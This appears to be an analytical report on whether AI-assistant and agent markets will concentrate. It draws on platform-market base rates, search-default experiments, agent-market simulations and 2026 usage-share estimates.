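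Regulators in London and Brussels examined the same two companies and raised similar concerns about switching, but one accepted voluntary changes and the other imposed legal duties. An accurate forecast of a market is therefore not enough to predict what regulators will do.

### A precedent for business use of AI

Cloud customers are mostly companies with engineers and purchasing departments, and they don't get a provider by default the way phone users get a search engine. They pay for what they use. Each additional customer requires more servers and electricity, so a provider can't take the market by giving its service away, as Google did with search and Android. Businesses buy access to AI models on similar terms, often through the cloud providers' marketplaces, and every request uses computing power. A free assistant that comes with a phone has more in common with web search. If these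 similarities matter, the market for business AI should keep several large suppliers even if one assistant comes to dominate the consumer market.

The comparison between cloud and AI is weakest on switching. Moving a company's databases to another cloud can take months, while a programmer can often switch an application to another AI model with small changes. Market shares in business AI could therefore change faster than they have in cloud. The difference in switching effort may narrow, because the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving between clouds "at least to a degree".

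Whether cloud counts as a concentrated market depends on the measure. Three firms hold 63 percent of the market, but its HHI of 1,450 is equivalent to about seven equal firms and is below the American merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. With so few cases in the reference class, how cloud is classified can change the forecast a great deal. The earlier example started with even odds between two views, that such markets concentrate nine times in ten and that they do so half the time. Counting cloud as a third independent case of concentration gave the first view a probability of 85 percent. If cloud is instead counted as a market that stayed divided, that probability falls to 39 percent, because this outcome is five times as likely under the second view.

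## Larger samples: how often platform markets concentrate

Web search, mobile operating systems, app stores and cloud computing come to mind as precedents because each made a few companies enormous. Forecasters who count only the cases they remember are selecting by outcome, so they overestimate the base rate of concentration.

Suppose 30 of 100 platform markets became concentrated and 70 stayed divided. An analyst who remembers 80 percent of the concentrated markets but only 10 percent of the divided ones would list 24 concentrated markets and 7 divided ones. Estimating the base rate of concentration from that list would give 77 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. Four markets picked at random from the list would all be concentrated about a third of the time, compared with less than 1 percent of the time for four picked from the full 100.

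A researcher can avoid the problem by listing markets before looking up what happened to them. Few studies do this completely, and some large samples have the same flaw in another form.

### Samples built from winners or failures

In *The Future of Platforms*, Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer (2020) give the best-known count of failed platforms. They used Forbes magazine's list of the 2,000 largest public companies to identify the 43 biggest platform companies between 1995 and 2015. In those companies' annual reports and shareholder filings, they found 209 direct competitors that had failed or disappeared as independent companies. Most of the 209 (174) were transaction platforms, which connect buyers and sellers, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2019). They lasted 4.9 years on average.

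The 17 percent of platforms in the sample that succeeded (43 of 252) is not a success rate for platforms in general, because the sample leaves out every platform that never competed with one of the 43 giants, whether it failed or survived as a modest business. The sample also counts companies rather than markets. A winner with five failed rivals may be in a market that tipped or in one that several survivors share. Cusumano and colleagues blame the failures mainly on charging one side of the market the wrong price, overspending on subsidies, and entering too late, and of these only late entry points clearly to tipping.

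Pidun, Reeves and Schüssler, of the consultancy BCG, studied more than 100 failed "ecosystems", most of them digital platforms. Only 5 percent of the failures were long-established leaders. This is weak evidence that leaders are safe, because few platforms ever become leaders, so they would make up a small part of any list of failures. To learn how often leaders fall, one would need to know how many there were.

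McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*, counted the links in billions of posts on Reddit and Twitter. The ten most-linked websites received about 35 percent of Reddit's links in 2006 and 60 percent in 2019. On Twitter, their share rose from about 50 percent in 2011 to more than 70 percent in 2019. These figures don't depend on selecting successful companies, but they combine many markets. A video site, a shop and an encyclopedia could all receive a larger share of links without any of their markets becoming more concentrated.

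McCarthy and colleagues looked at separate markets for 12 online services, such as ride-sharing. For each service, they chose a "champion" by hand, such as Uber, and added its top three rivals. They report that one large player usually dominates each service, but starting from a champion makes that result much more likely.

### Nineteen software markets

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win*, chose their markets with less regard to the outcome. They studied 19 markets for personal-computer products and services, including word processors, web browsers and internet access, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. They picked this field because people expected it to have strong network effects, and within it they took the most important categories they could find data for. Most of the markets had two or three firms and one dominant brand.

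However, the dominant brand often changed. In 17 of the 19 markets, at least one brand overtook another in market share, over an average of about nine years. To measure quality, Tellis and colleagues had two raters score reviews in computer magazines. In 30 of the 34 cases of overtaking, the brand that moved ahead was already better or had recently become better. The spreadsheet Excel, for example, came out for the PC in 1987 and passed Lotus in the reviews in 1989 and in sales in 1993. In a statistical test, quality ratings predicted later market shares and not the reverse, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply favouring popular products. Even *Quality May Not Win* (Ratchford 2009), a commentary on the study, called its evidence for software "compelling".

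This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that a better product can displace a leader. But one dominant brand usually replaced another, so the evidence does not show that the markets were unconcentrated.

The study's average reign of 3.8 years is also too short, because it leaves out the time that leaders stayed on top after the data ended. Tellis and colleagues in effect divided the years of data by the number of leaders, so word processors, with three leaders in 14 years, have an average reign of 4.7 years. Microsoft Word was still the leader when the data ended and remained so long afterwards. Microsoft products were the last leaders in half of the 16 markets for which the study names the leaders. The 19 markets are therefore far from independent, because Microsoft's control of the PC operating system may have influenced many of the results.

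### Fifty-five app categories

A newer sample comes from Shopify, whose software runs online shops for 2.7 million merchants. Other companies sell these merchants add-on apps for tasks such as collecting reviews or recovering abandoned shopping carts. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (Assabese, Celis and Destefanis, 2026) calculated the HHI for 55 app categories in September 2025.

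They classed 20 percent of the 55 categories as highly concentrated, 29 percent as moderately concentrated and the other 51 percent as less concentrated. Their threshold for high concentration was an HHI of 2,500, as in the 2010 American merger guidelines. At the current threshold of 1,800, at least 18 categories, or about a third, would be highly concentrated. The top app's share ranged from 11.4 percent for discount tools to 81.9 percent for "social proof", which includes displays of a shop's Instagram posts.

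Selection affects this sample too, but in the opposite direction. Shopify had 231 categories, and Assabese and colleagues analysed only those with at least 20 apps in use. They found that categories with more apps were less concentrated, so the categories they left out probably include many where one or two apps have nearly all the users. The true rate across all Shopify categories is therefore probably above 20 percent.

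The leader changed in 92 percent of categories over seven years. Assabese and colleagues compared growth in 50 categories, and newer apps grew faster than older ones in 88 percent of them. Two of the three researchers work for Judge.me, which leads the product-review category with a 47.7 percent share, though the finding that leaders are easily displaced does little to promote the company.

Most of these apps are simple tools with little network effect, since a shop gains nothing when other shops use the same discount app. They are better evidence about small businesses that depend on someone else's platform than about the platform itself. The chat category is the closest to agent intermediation. Its concentration had been falling for more than two years before Shopify introduced its own chat app. That app now has 67.8 percent of installations, which fits the lesson from app stores about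 companies that own the underlying platform.

### Measuring tipping in game consoles

Counting concentrated markets does not show how much of the concentration is due to network effects. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2008) proposes measuring that portion, called tipping, as the difference between the leader's expected share and the share it would have had if the network effect had been weaker.

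They applied this to the contest between Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 in the 1990s. Players want the console with more games, and developers make more games for the console with more players. Dubé and colleagues estimated the strength of each link from sales, prices and numbers of games, then simulated the first 25 months of competition 5,000 times. With the network effect at its estimated strength, the leading console ended with an average of 83 percent of all consoles sold. When they cut the value players place on games to a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the estimate, the leader's share was 55 to 59 percent. Network effects added at least 23 percentage points to the leader's share.

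Most of that increase came between three-quarters and full strength. In the two-platform model, too, shares change slowly until the network effect is nearly as strong as taste, then move sharply. A forecaster who overestimated the network effect in such a market by a third could predict a near-monopoly when the market would actually split almost evenly.

The strength of the network effect also changed the likely winner. With a weaker effect, Nintendo led in every simulation because its console was cheaper to make. With the full effect, Sony led in 84 percent of simulations because it attracted more games for a given number of players.

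The result also depends on how much buyers care about future games, which Dubé and colleagues had to assume. In their main case, players value a benefit a month away at 90 percent of the same benefit today, and a benefit a year away at 28 percent. If the monthly figure is 80 percent, the leader's share falls back to about 59 percent. The simulations also assume that nobody buys both consoles, and Dubé and colleagues warn against reading them as an explanation of what happened. Their evidence best supports the claim that a real market can be near the threshold where small differences matter.

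### Divided markets and fallen leaders

Console makers have had to compete for the market again with each new generation of consoles. Marchand (2016), in *The power of an installed base to combat lifecycle decline*, counts about eight generations between 1972 and 2014, or roughly one every six years. Liu (2014) notes that Nintendo lost a dominant position. In the generation that began in 2005, Nintendo sold about 102 million Wii consoles, Sony about 87 million PlayStation 3s and Microsoft about 84 million Xbox 360s. Their shares were 37, 32 and 31 percent, which gives an HHI of about 3,360, almost the lowest possible for three firms. Corts and Lederman point to one reason consoles can coexist. When developers release a game on several consoles, buyers of one console help increase the supply of games for the others.

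Ride-hailing is more concentrated, even though riders and drivers often use more than one app (*Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option*, 2025). Uber had 71 percent of the American market in 2022, according to figures in *Digitale Monopole* (Beyer, 2023). If Lyft had the rest, the HHI was about 5,880. This multi-homing may have kept Lyft in business, but it did not bring the two companies close to an even split. Uber's size at home helped it little in China, where it subsidised riders and drivers at a heavy loss and eventually sold its business to its rival Didi.

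Several early leaders in social networking collapsed despite strong network effects. Myspace lost its lead to Facebook. StudiVZ, the leading network in German-speaking countries, had more than 15 million members in 2009 but lost that position after Facebook arrived. According to Beyer, Facebook's owner, Meta, had 78 percent of social media page views worldwide in 2022. Because people use several networks, Meta's share would be different if measured by users or time spent.

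The messaging market looks divided worldwide but concentrated within most countries. WhatsApp leads in India and Brazil, WeChat in China, Line in Japan and KakaoTalk in South Korea. Each app is useful mainly because its users' friends and family are on it, and most people's friends and family live in the same country. Cryptocurrencies also have network effects but no single winner. *Cryptoasset Competition and Market Concentration in the Presence of Network Effects* (2021) attributes the lack of one to differences between the currencies and to the ease of switching between them or holding several.

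In *Fragile Giants*, Barnett (2023) accepts that platform markets tend to converge on a few providers, but concludes from the rise and fall of leading platforms that they often face substantial pressure from competitors. These findings are compatible because a market can stay concentrated while its leader changes. Frequent changes of leader are a reason to doubt a forecast that OpenAI will lead in 2031, but not a forecast that some company will have more than half of the market.

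### Features against outcomes

The next table compares eight markets on seven features from economic theory. App stores have no row because their market shares depend largely on who controls the phone. Most entries are rough judgments.

| Market | Strong network effect | Differing tastes | Users multi-home | High switching costs | High fixed costs | Data feedback | Defaults matter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
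| Web search | no | no | no | no | yes | partly | yes | One firm with 90 percent |
| Mobile operating systems | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | Two systems, with 68.5 and 31.3 percent of mobile web traffic |
| Cloud computing | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | Three firms with 63 percent together |
| Game consoles | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | no | Three firms, changing leaders |
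| Ride-hailing, United States | yes | no | yes | no | partly | partly | no | One firm with 71 percent |
| Social networks | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | One firm with 78 percent of page views |
| Messaging | yes | no | yes | partly | no | no | partly | Different leaders by country |
| PC word processors and spreadsheets | yes | no | no | yes | partly | no | partly | One dominant brand, changing leaders |

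Five of the eight markets ended up with one firm or brand well ahead of the rest. The exceptions were cloud computing, consoles and messaging. A strong network effect does little to separate the two groups, since four of the six markets that have one ended up with a clear leader, compared with one of the two that lack it. Whether users' tastes differ separates them somewhat better. Three of the four markets where users want much the same thing have a clear leader, or all four if messaging is judged country by country, compared with one of the three where tastes differ.

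That pattern could easily be luck. Suppose a feature doubled the chance of concentration from 40 to 80 percent, and a researcher compared four markets with the feature to four without it. There would still be a 19 percent chance of finding no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. The problem is worse with seven features. A formula with one weight for each feature and a constant has eight adjustable numbers, which is normally enough to match any eight outcomes exactly, so its fit to past cases might not make it reliable for predicting the next one.

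Some of the eight cases are also related. Google paid for Android with money from search, Microsoft sold cloud services to companies that already used its PC software, and Meta owns both WhatsApp and Facebook. If each of these three pairs counts as one and a half cases, as search and mobile might, the total is six and a half. The Shopify categories and the 19 software markets also provide less evidence than the same number of independent markets would, because each group shared a platform owner or a dominant supplier.

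Hindsight also affects the entries. In 1999, people used several search engines for different purposes, so a careful observer might have written "yes" under both differing tastes and multi-homing. It is easier to say that everyone wanted the same thing from a search engine now that almost everyone has chosen Google.

### The case for a narrow class

Someone who favors the four precedents could reply that a few close comparisons are more useful than many distant ones. Discount apps for online shops have little in common with an assistant that a billion people might use, so a large sample of such apps may give a precise estimate of concentration that doesn't apply to AI agents.

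The reply is sound when the classes differ enough. Suppose the market for assistants has a true 70 percent chance of concentrating. An estimate from four markets of exactly the same kind would have a typical error of 23 percentage points because the sample is so small. An estimate from 55 markets of another kind, with a true rate of 35 percent, would have a sampling error of only 6 points but would be centred 35 points too low, so the narrow class of four would be the better guide. If the true rate in the broad class were 60 percent, its typical error from sampling and bias combined would be about 12 points, and the broad class would be the better guide.

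This calculation assumes that the four similar markets were a fair sample of their kind. People picked the usual four precedents after they had become famous, so those are not a fair sample. A fair narrow class should be defined by features visible at the start. One candidate is consumer services that take a request and choose among suppliers. This class would include web search, ride-hailing, hotel booking, price-comparison sites and voice assistants. Only web search is among the usual precedents.

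## Experiments on defaults, switching and simulated agent markets

Counts of past markets give a base rate, but they can't show why customers stay with the leader. Some prefer it, some have never tried anything else, and some mean to switch but never do. Experiments can separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time for randomly chosen groups. Allcott and colleagues did this for web search by paying Google users to try Bing.

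### What happened when Google users tried Bing

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A browser extension, which 2,354 participants installed on a desktop or laptop, recorded their searches for the next two months. The researchers excluded people who seldom searched, had no single regular search engine or dropped out, which left 1,461 participants. Google was the regular search engine for 96 percent of them.

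The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments. People in the active-choice group chose a default search engine and followed instructions to set it. The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, then received no further instructions. The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, then actively chose a default.

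Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. When asked, only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing, while 14 percent of Bing users switched to Google. The first figure represents about two people in a group of 149, so the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent, which would still leave Google far ahead.

Trying Bing had a much larger effect. The $10 offer persuaded 58 percent of Google users to switch for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who switched chose to keep Bing after the payments ended. Their ratings moved about half a point towards Bing on a five-point scale comparing the two search engines, closing more than a third of the original gap. In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

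In the default-change group, 81 percent took the $10. Among them, Bing's share of searches fell from 100 percent to 66 percent after a week and 60 percent after two weeks, and 46 percent were still on Bing after two months. Asked why they had stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Including people who refused the money, Bing's final share of searches was about 2.5 percent in the active-choice group, 22 percent in the switch-bonus group and 40 percent in the default-change group. The difference between 2.5 and 22 percent measures the effect of experience, because both groups made a deliberate choice but only the switch-bonus group had used Bing first. Much of the difference between 22 and 40 percent comes from inertia, but some may also come from more people accepting the default-change group's two-day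 offer than the switch-bonus group's two-week offer.

### Negligible switching costs, but many inattentive users

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of search-engine choice to these results. They estimated that the cost of switching is only 0.4 cents per two-week period, but that 34 percent of users never reconsider their default. The two findings are compatible because most people who have Google as the default think they prefer it, so making it easier to switch changes little. Inattention becomes visible only when many people would reject the default, as in the default-change group.

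Let φ be the share of users who never reconsider, and p the share of the others who would choose Bing. If switching costs are negligible, then

Bing's share when Google is the default = (1 − φ) × p

Bing's share when Bing is the default = φ + (1 − φ) × p

In the model, 18 percent of Chrome users would choose Bing if they knew it well. With φ at 34 percent, Bing's share if all Chrome users were this well informed would be 0.66 × 18, or about 12 percent, with Google as the default, and 34 + 12, or 46 percent, with Bing as the default. The difference always equals φ, so being the default adds 34 percentage points to a product's share however good the two products are. Bing's estimated share on Chrome is only 1.3 percent because most Chrome users have little experience of Bing and expect it to be worse than it is.

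The next table gives the model's predictions for the American desktop market, with Google and Bing as the only search engines. The HHI is calculated from the predicted shares.

| Policy | Google's share (percent) | HHI | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9 | 8,030 | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6 | 7,830 | $0.07 |
| Google shares its search data | 88.9 | 8,030 | $0.01 |
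| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1 | 5,000 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1 | 6,160 | $0.06 |
| All users informed and attentive (hypothetical) | 75.8 | 6,330 | $5.92 |

Making Bing the default would reduce concentration most, but it would leave inattentive people who strongly prefer Google with a search engine they don't want. A two-week trial followed by a choice avoids that problem, though it would be hard to implement. Even if everyone were informed and attentive, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market. By this estimate, inattention and lack of experience account for about 13 percentage points of its share.

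Data sharing has almost no effect in the model. Judging by its logs, Bing's results would improve only slightly, and people who never use Bing would not notice. Bing's users also seem to respond weakly to quality. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. This cut clicks on the top result by 15 percentage points but lowered Bing's later share by only an estimated 3.4 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

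The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer. The weakest part of the study is its estimates of the value of data, which assume that more data helps only by improving which results appear and in what order. Besides Gentzkow's consulting for Google, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. However, they registered their analysis plan before collecting data, and the results were not wholly favorable to either company.

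### Choice screens on real phones

Regulators have tried something like the active-choice treatment on a much larger scale. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured the effect of three interventions on Google's market share. Google lost less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area, but more than 10 points in Russia and in Turkey.

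The three remedies differed, according to Decarolis, Li and Paternollo's 2023 working paper of the same title. In the EEA, a choice screen appeared only when someone set up a new Android phone, and the search engines on it changed regularly. Russia gave all Android users a choice between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate over the default.

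A strong rival seems to matter as much as the remedy. Yandex could compete with Google on quality in Russia, and it was willing to invest in Turkey. The working paper estimated that the EEA screen would have lowered Google's share by about 3 points if it had covered every Android phone, and by about the same if it had always listed the strongest local rival. Both figures are provisional, because other estimates changed between the working paper and the published version. The estimate for Russia rose from 7 points to more than 10, and the one for the EEA fell from under 2 to under 1.

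The small effect in the EEA is close to the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues predicted for a choice screen in Chrome, which gives some reason to trust a model based on a paid panel. DuckDuckGo, a small rival search engine, had expected a much larger effect. Its tests with 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia suggested that a menu would cut Google's mobile market share by 16 to 22 percent, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). A menu shown only on new phones could not have had that effect quickly, but even the estimate for all Android phones is much lower.

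The design of the screen still makes some difference. DuckDuckGo told the CMA that a redesigned Android screen had raised its selection rate by about 40 percent in countries where it was about as well known as in Britain. When few people select a search engine, an increase of that size is small in absolute terms, for example from 3 percent to 4.2 percent.

The evidence from phones may soon improve. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe an experiment with six groups of desktop users and nine groups of iPhone users. Some iPhone users choose from a list of five search engines, while others see the list with Google last or without Google. Another group installs a shortcut that makes DuckDuckGo the default. The researchers use a second phase to check whether any changes last. Data collection was under way in September 2025, but no results had appeared by early December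 2026. The list without Google should be especially informative, because it makes people try an alternative on a phone, where assistants can also be defaults.

### What could carry over to assistants

An assistant, like a search engine, is hard to judge without using it. If people know rival assistants only by reputation, a menu will mostly favour the best-known name, while a free trial or a temporary default could change many people's minds. Some people will probably also keep the default assistant through inattention, as they do with search engines. If 30 percent of phone owners would choose the built-in assistant over its main rival after trying both, but 34 percent never reconsider the default, the built-in assistant gets 34 + 0.66 × 30, or about 54 percent. If only 10 percent never reconsider, perhaps because people pay closer attention to a product that spends their money, it gets 37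 percent.

The effect of experience may be weaker for assistants, since many people already try several. Allcott and colleagues excluded people without a regular search engine, and few of the rest used a second one much. Someone who has used both ChatGPT and Gemini is more like the study's Bing users, who mostly knew Google already. Bing users who were paid to use Google for two weeks were no more likely to choose it afterward than Bing users who were only asked to choose. Each group had only about 30 people, so this comparison is rough.

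The switching-cost estimate is the least likely to apply to AI assistants, because it measures the cost of changing a browser setting, while an assistant may hold its user's saved cards, preferences and permissions. The estimate of data's value may not apply either, because it comes from clicks on search results, and an assistant might learn more or less from completed tasks than from clicks.

### Simulated competition among assistants

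Researchers have also begun to study AI agents in simulated markets, measuring either how users divide among agents or how agents divide their orders among sellers. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) studies how users divide among agents, using AI models that answer factual questions.

The market has ten simulated users, five of whom ask a question at each step. They tend to pick models that have answered them correctly before, but occasionally try others, and they update their preferences after each answer. Six models compete for the first 100 steps, then a seventh joins them for another 100. The seventh model is Qwen3 in one version and DeepSeek V3.2 in the other. In an ordinary test on the same questions, Qwen3 had the best score and DeepSeek V3.2 had an average one.

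| Late entrant | HHI before entry | HHI after entry | Qwen3's share after entry (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1,941 | 2,430 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,177 | 3,789 | 57.8 |

If market shares were proportional to test scores, Qwen3 would have 28.9 percent of the market and the HHI would be about 1,800. Both simulated markets became more concentrated than that, even though they had no network effects, defaults or prices. Users return to a model that has given them correct answers, so a model that succeeds early gets used more.

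Arriving early also helped. With the same seven models in the market, Qwen3 had a 57.8 percent share when it was there from the start and 36 percent when it arrived late. Some of that gap might close with time, because the lower figure includes the period when users were discovering Qwen3. The rise in HHI after DeepSeek's arrival is hard to interpret without a matching run that has no entrant, because users may have just continued to settle on Qwen3.

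Kim and colleagues also define retention as the share of a user's next few questions that go to a model after the user first tries it. An assistant with a small market share could have high retention if it served a particular group well. They report market share and HHI but not retention. With ten users and one reported outcome per version, chance could explain some of the differences. The simulation also assumes that users react to every right or wrong answer. Real users may react much less, as they did when the Bing experiment reversed the search results.

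### How agents divide orders among sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which assistants buy from agents that represent restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. Each assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them and pays for an offer. A purchase has value only if it meets all of the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

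When the assistants received the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, going from three results to a hundred lowered the total benefit to customers by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All the models were strongly biased towards the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

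That bias would concentrate sales if the same large sellers always replied first, but it could spread sales across more sellers if response times varied. Bansal and colleagues measured the benefit to customers rather than sellers' market shares, so their main results don't show which would happen. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers before buying.

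*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured seller concentration directly. Fifty AI agents, each representing a company with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms on each of 30 simulated days. Each agent ranked three firms, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with enough room. Firms that turned away loads raised their prices.

When GPT agents could see all 20 firms, the top three firms received 62 to 96 percent of first choices on the first day, depending on the run. The agents could not see each other's choices, but they judged the same information similarly. Loads then moved to other firms as trucks filled and prices rose. The top three's share settled at about 42 percent, compared with 18 percent under random choice.

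The number of firms on each agent's list also affected concentration, though not for every model. With GPT, the top three firms' final share stayed between 26 and 31 percent for lists of up to ten firms, then rose to 40 percent for 15 firms and 43 percent for 20. With Gemini, the share followed a similar pattern and reached 51 percent. With Claude, it stayed between 25 and 31 percent at every list length.

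Longer lists put the same favourite in front of more agents. When each agent sees three of the 20 firms at random, the favourite appears on 15 percent of lists. Agents who saw it chose it 57 percent of the time, so it got about 9 percent of all choices. When every agent saw all 20 firms, it got 14 percent. This greater exposure explains much of the pattern, but Claude agents given the same kinds of lists did not show the same rise, so the model also matters.

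Another test shows that concentration can fall sharply among model suppliers without falling much among the firms that agents choose. Ezaki and colleagues split the shippers almost equally among GPT, Claude and Gemini, which lowered the HHI among model suppliers from 10,000 to about 3,340. But the top three trucking firms' share fell only from 46 to 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. All three models favoured the same firm on the first day, so using several of them did little to spread the orders. Displaying each firm's remaining capacity did much more, cutting the top three's share to 29 percent.

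The first-day concentration might last longer in markets without freight's capacity limits, such as software, where one company can serve almost everyone who chooses it. But the fifty agents had identical instructions except for their main priority, such as cost or reliability. Agents designed by different companies would probably agree less often, and Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day result as an upper bound.

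Control over the ranking can matter more to customers than concentration does. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one platform, one shopping agent and six sellers of different quality. The agent is a formula that favors products near the top of the list, and Affonso based this preference on tests of real AI models. The platform and sellers use learning algorithms to increase their profits.

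When the platform ranked by quality, sellers' attempts to manipulate the agent did not harm customers on average. When the platform could learn to favour sellers that paid for position, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent, and customers' benefit was 37 percent lower than in a market with quality ranking and no manipulation. The HHI doesn't measure this kind of harm, because it is calculated from the sizes of sellers' shares, regardless of which seller holds each share.

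### Testing simulations against real markets

None of these four simulations includes a phone maker's default, an assistant maker that cuts its price or a large shop that refuses outside agents. They can show that a mechanism can concentrate a market and which changes weaken it, but not how likely the real market is to concentrate, because that depends on how strong each mechanism is among real users and firms.

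To make such simulations more useful, Kim and colleagues propose simulating competition among models whose real download counts or market shares are public, then comparing the simulated ranking with the real one. A harder test would use only information available before a new assistant's launch to predict its share a year later. This would show whether the simulation forecasts better than simply assuming that current shares will continue.

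## Usage data on AI assistants

In 2026, published estimates of ChatGPT's market share ranged from 46 percent of users in May to 95 percent of the visits that assistants sent to websites in August. Another estimate was 81 percent of sessions in September. All three can be roughly right because they count different things, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration is about 3,000 based on users and 9,000 based on visits sent to websites. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure before predicting how it will change.

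### Users, sessions and visits to websites

The data firm Sensor Tower reports the lowest share for ChatGPT. At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market, Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent, Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 percent, and every other assistant had less than 5 percent, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies*. The top three shares total 84.4 percent, close to the French authority's figure for AI agents that month, which suggests that the authority also counted people who only chat.

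Sensor Tower counts someone who uses both an assistant's app and its website as one user of that assistant, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so the shares are fractions of all the assistants' users added together. That total counts a person once for each assistant they use.

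The three known shares contribute 3,026 points to the HHI. The remaining 15.6 percent adds at most about 75 points, because no other assistant reaches 5 percent. The index is therefore between 3,026 and about 3,100.

The 81 percent figure comes from Graphite, a search-marketing agency that used traffic data from Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion website visits and app sessions in September. The count covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, and no rival reached 10 percent. The HHI is between about 6,630 and 6,740, depending on how the five rivals split the other 19 percent.

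Graphite left out some assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, but this explains little of the gap between 46 and 81 percent. Limiting Sensor Tower's count to the same six services would raise ChatGPT's share only to 55 percent, even if Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek had no users. Differences in how often people use each assistant explain more of the gap. Dividing September's sessions by May's users gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user. The calculation is rough because it mixes months and data firms, and session counts may miss people who use Gemini inside other Google products.

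Referrals are even more concentrated, with an HHI of about 9,030. ChatGPT sent 95% of the visits that websites received from AI assistants in August, and Gemini sent less than 3%, according to *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (Loupia, 2026). Google had already announced a billion monthly users for the Gemini app.

Of the three measures, referrals are the closest to agent intermediation because they show which assistant brings people to businesses. But they leave out purchases completed inside an assistant, and *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) reports that they are still a small share of website traffic. An assistant could also send few visits simply because it answers questions without links.

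ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). DeepSeek ranks in the top three by time spent, although Claude had more than twice as many users in May. If the combined share is 90 percent, the HHI could be anywhere from 2,700, if the three apps have equal shares, to about 8,100, if one app has nearly all of the 90 percent.

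### Using several assistants but relying on one

Two surveys published in 2026 asked people which assistants they use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI, recruited through Prolific in June 2026. She weighted their answers to match the estimated age and education of American AI users. Zou works for Profound, which sells AI marketing software. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks. The last column of the table divides the second column by the first.

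| Assistant | Used in the past month (percent of people) | Main assistant (percent of people) | Users who make it their main assistant (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7 | 58.2 | 68 |
| Gemini | 77.4 | 25.4 | 33 |
| Copilot | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12 |
| Claude | 34.1 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Meta AI | 20.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Grok | 19.9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Perplexity | 10.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 0.6 | 6 |

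The average participant had used almost three of the eight assistants in the past month. If each assistant a person used counts equally, ChatGPT has 29 percent of the total and the HHI is about 1,960. If only each person's main assistant counts, ChatGPT has 58 percent and the HHI is about 4,100. Both HHIs come from the same people in the same month, so the choice of measure alone more than doubles the HHI.

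The other survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), found that 82.4 percent of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9 percent at least three. It collected 388 responses in late 2025 through Reddit and professional networks, but only some respondents answered every question. About 80 percent used AI daily, and software developers were the largest group, so respondents probably try more assistants than most people do.

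Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible and that the market is not consolidating around one winner, but their figures on multi-homing don't establish either point. Someone who used Claude once in six months and ChatGPT for everything else counts as multi-homing. Zou's survey shows that people can use several assistants and still rely heavily on one.

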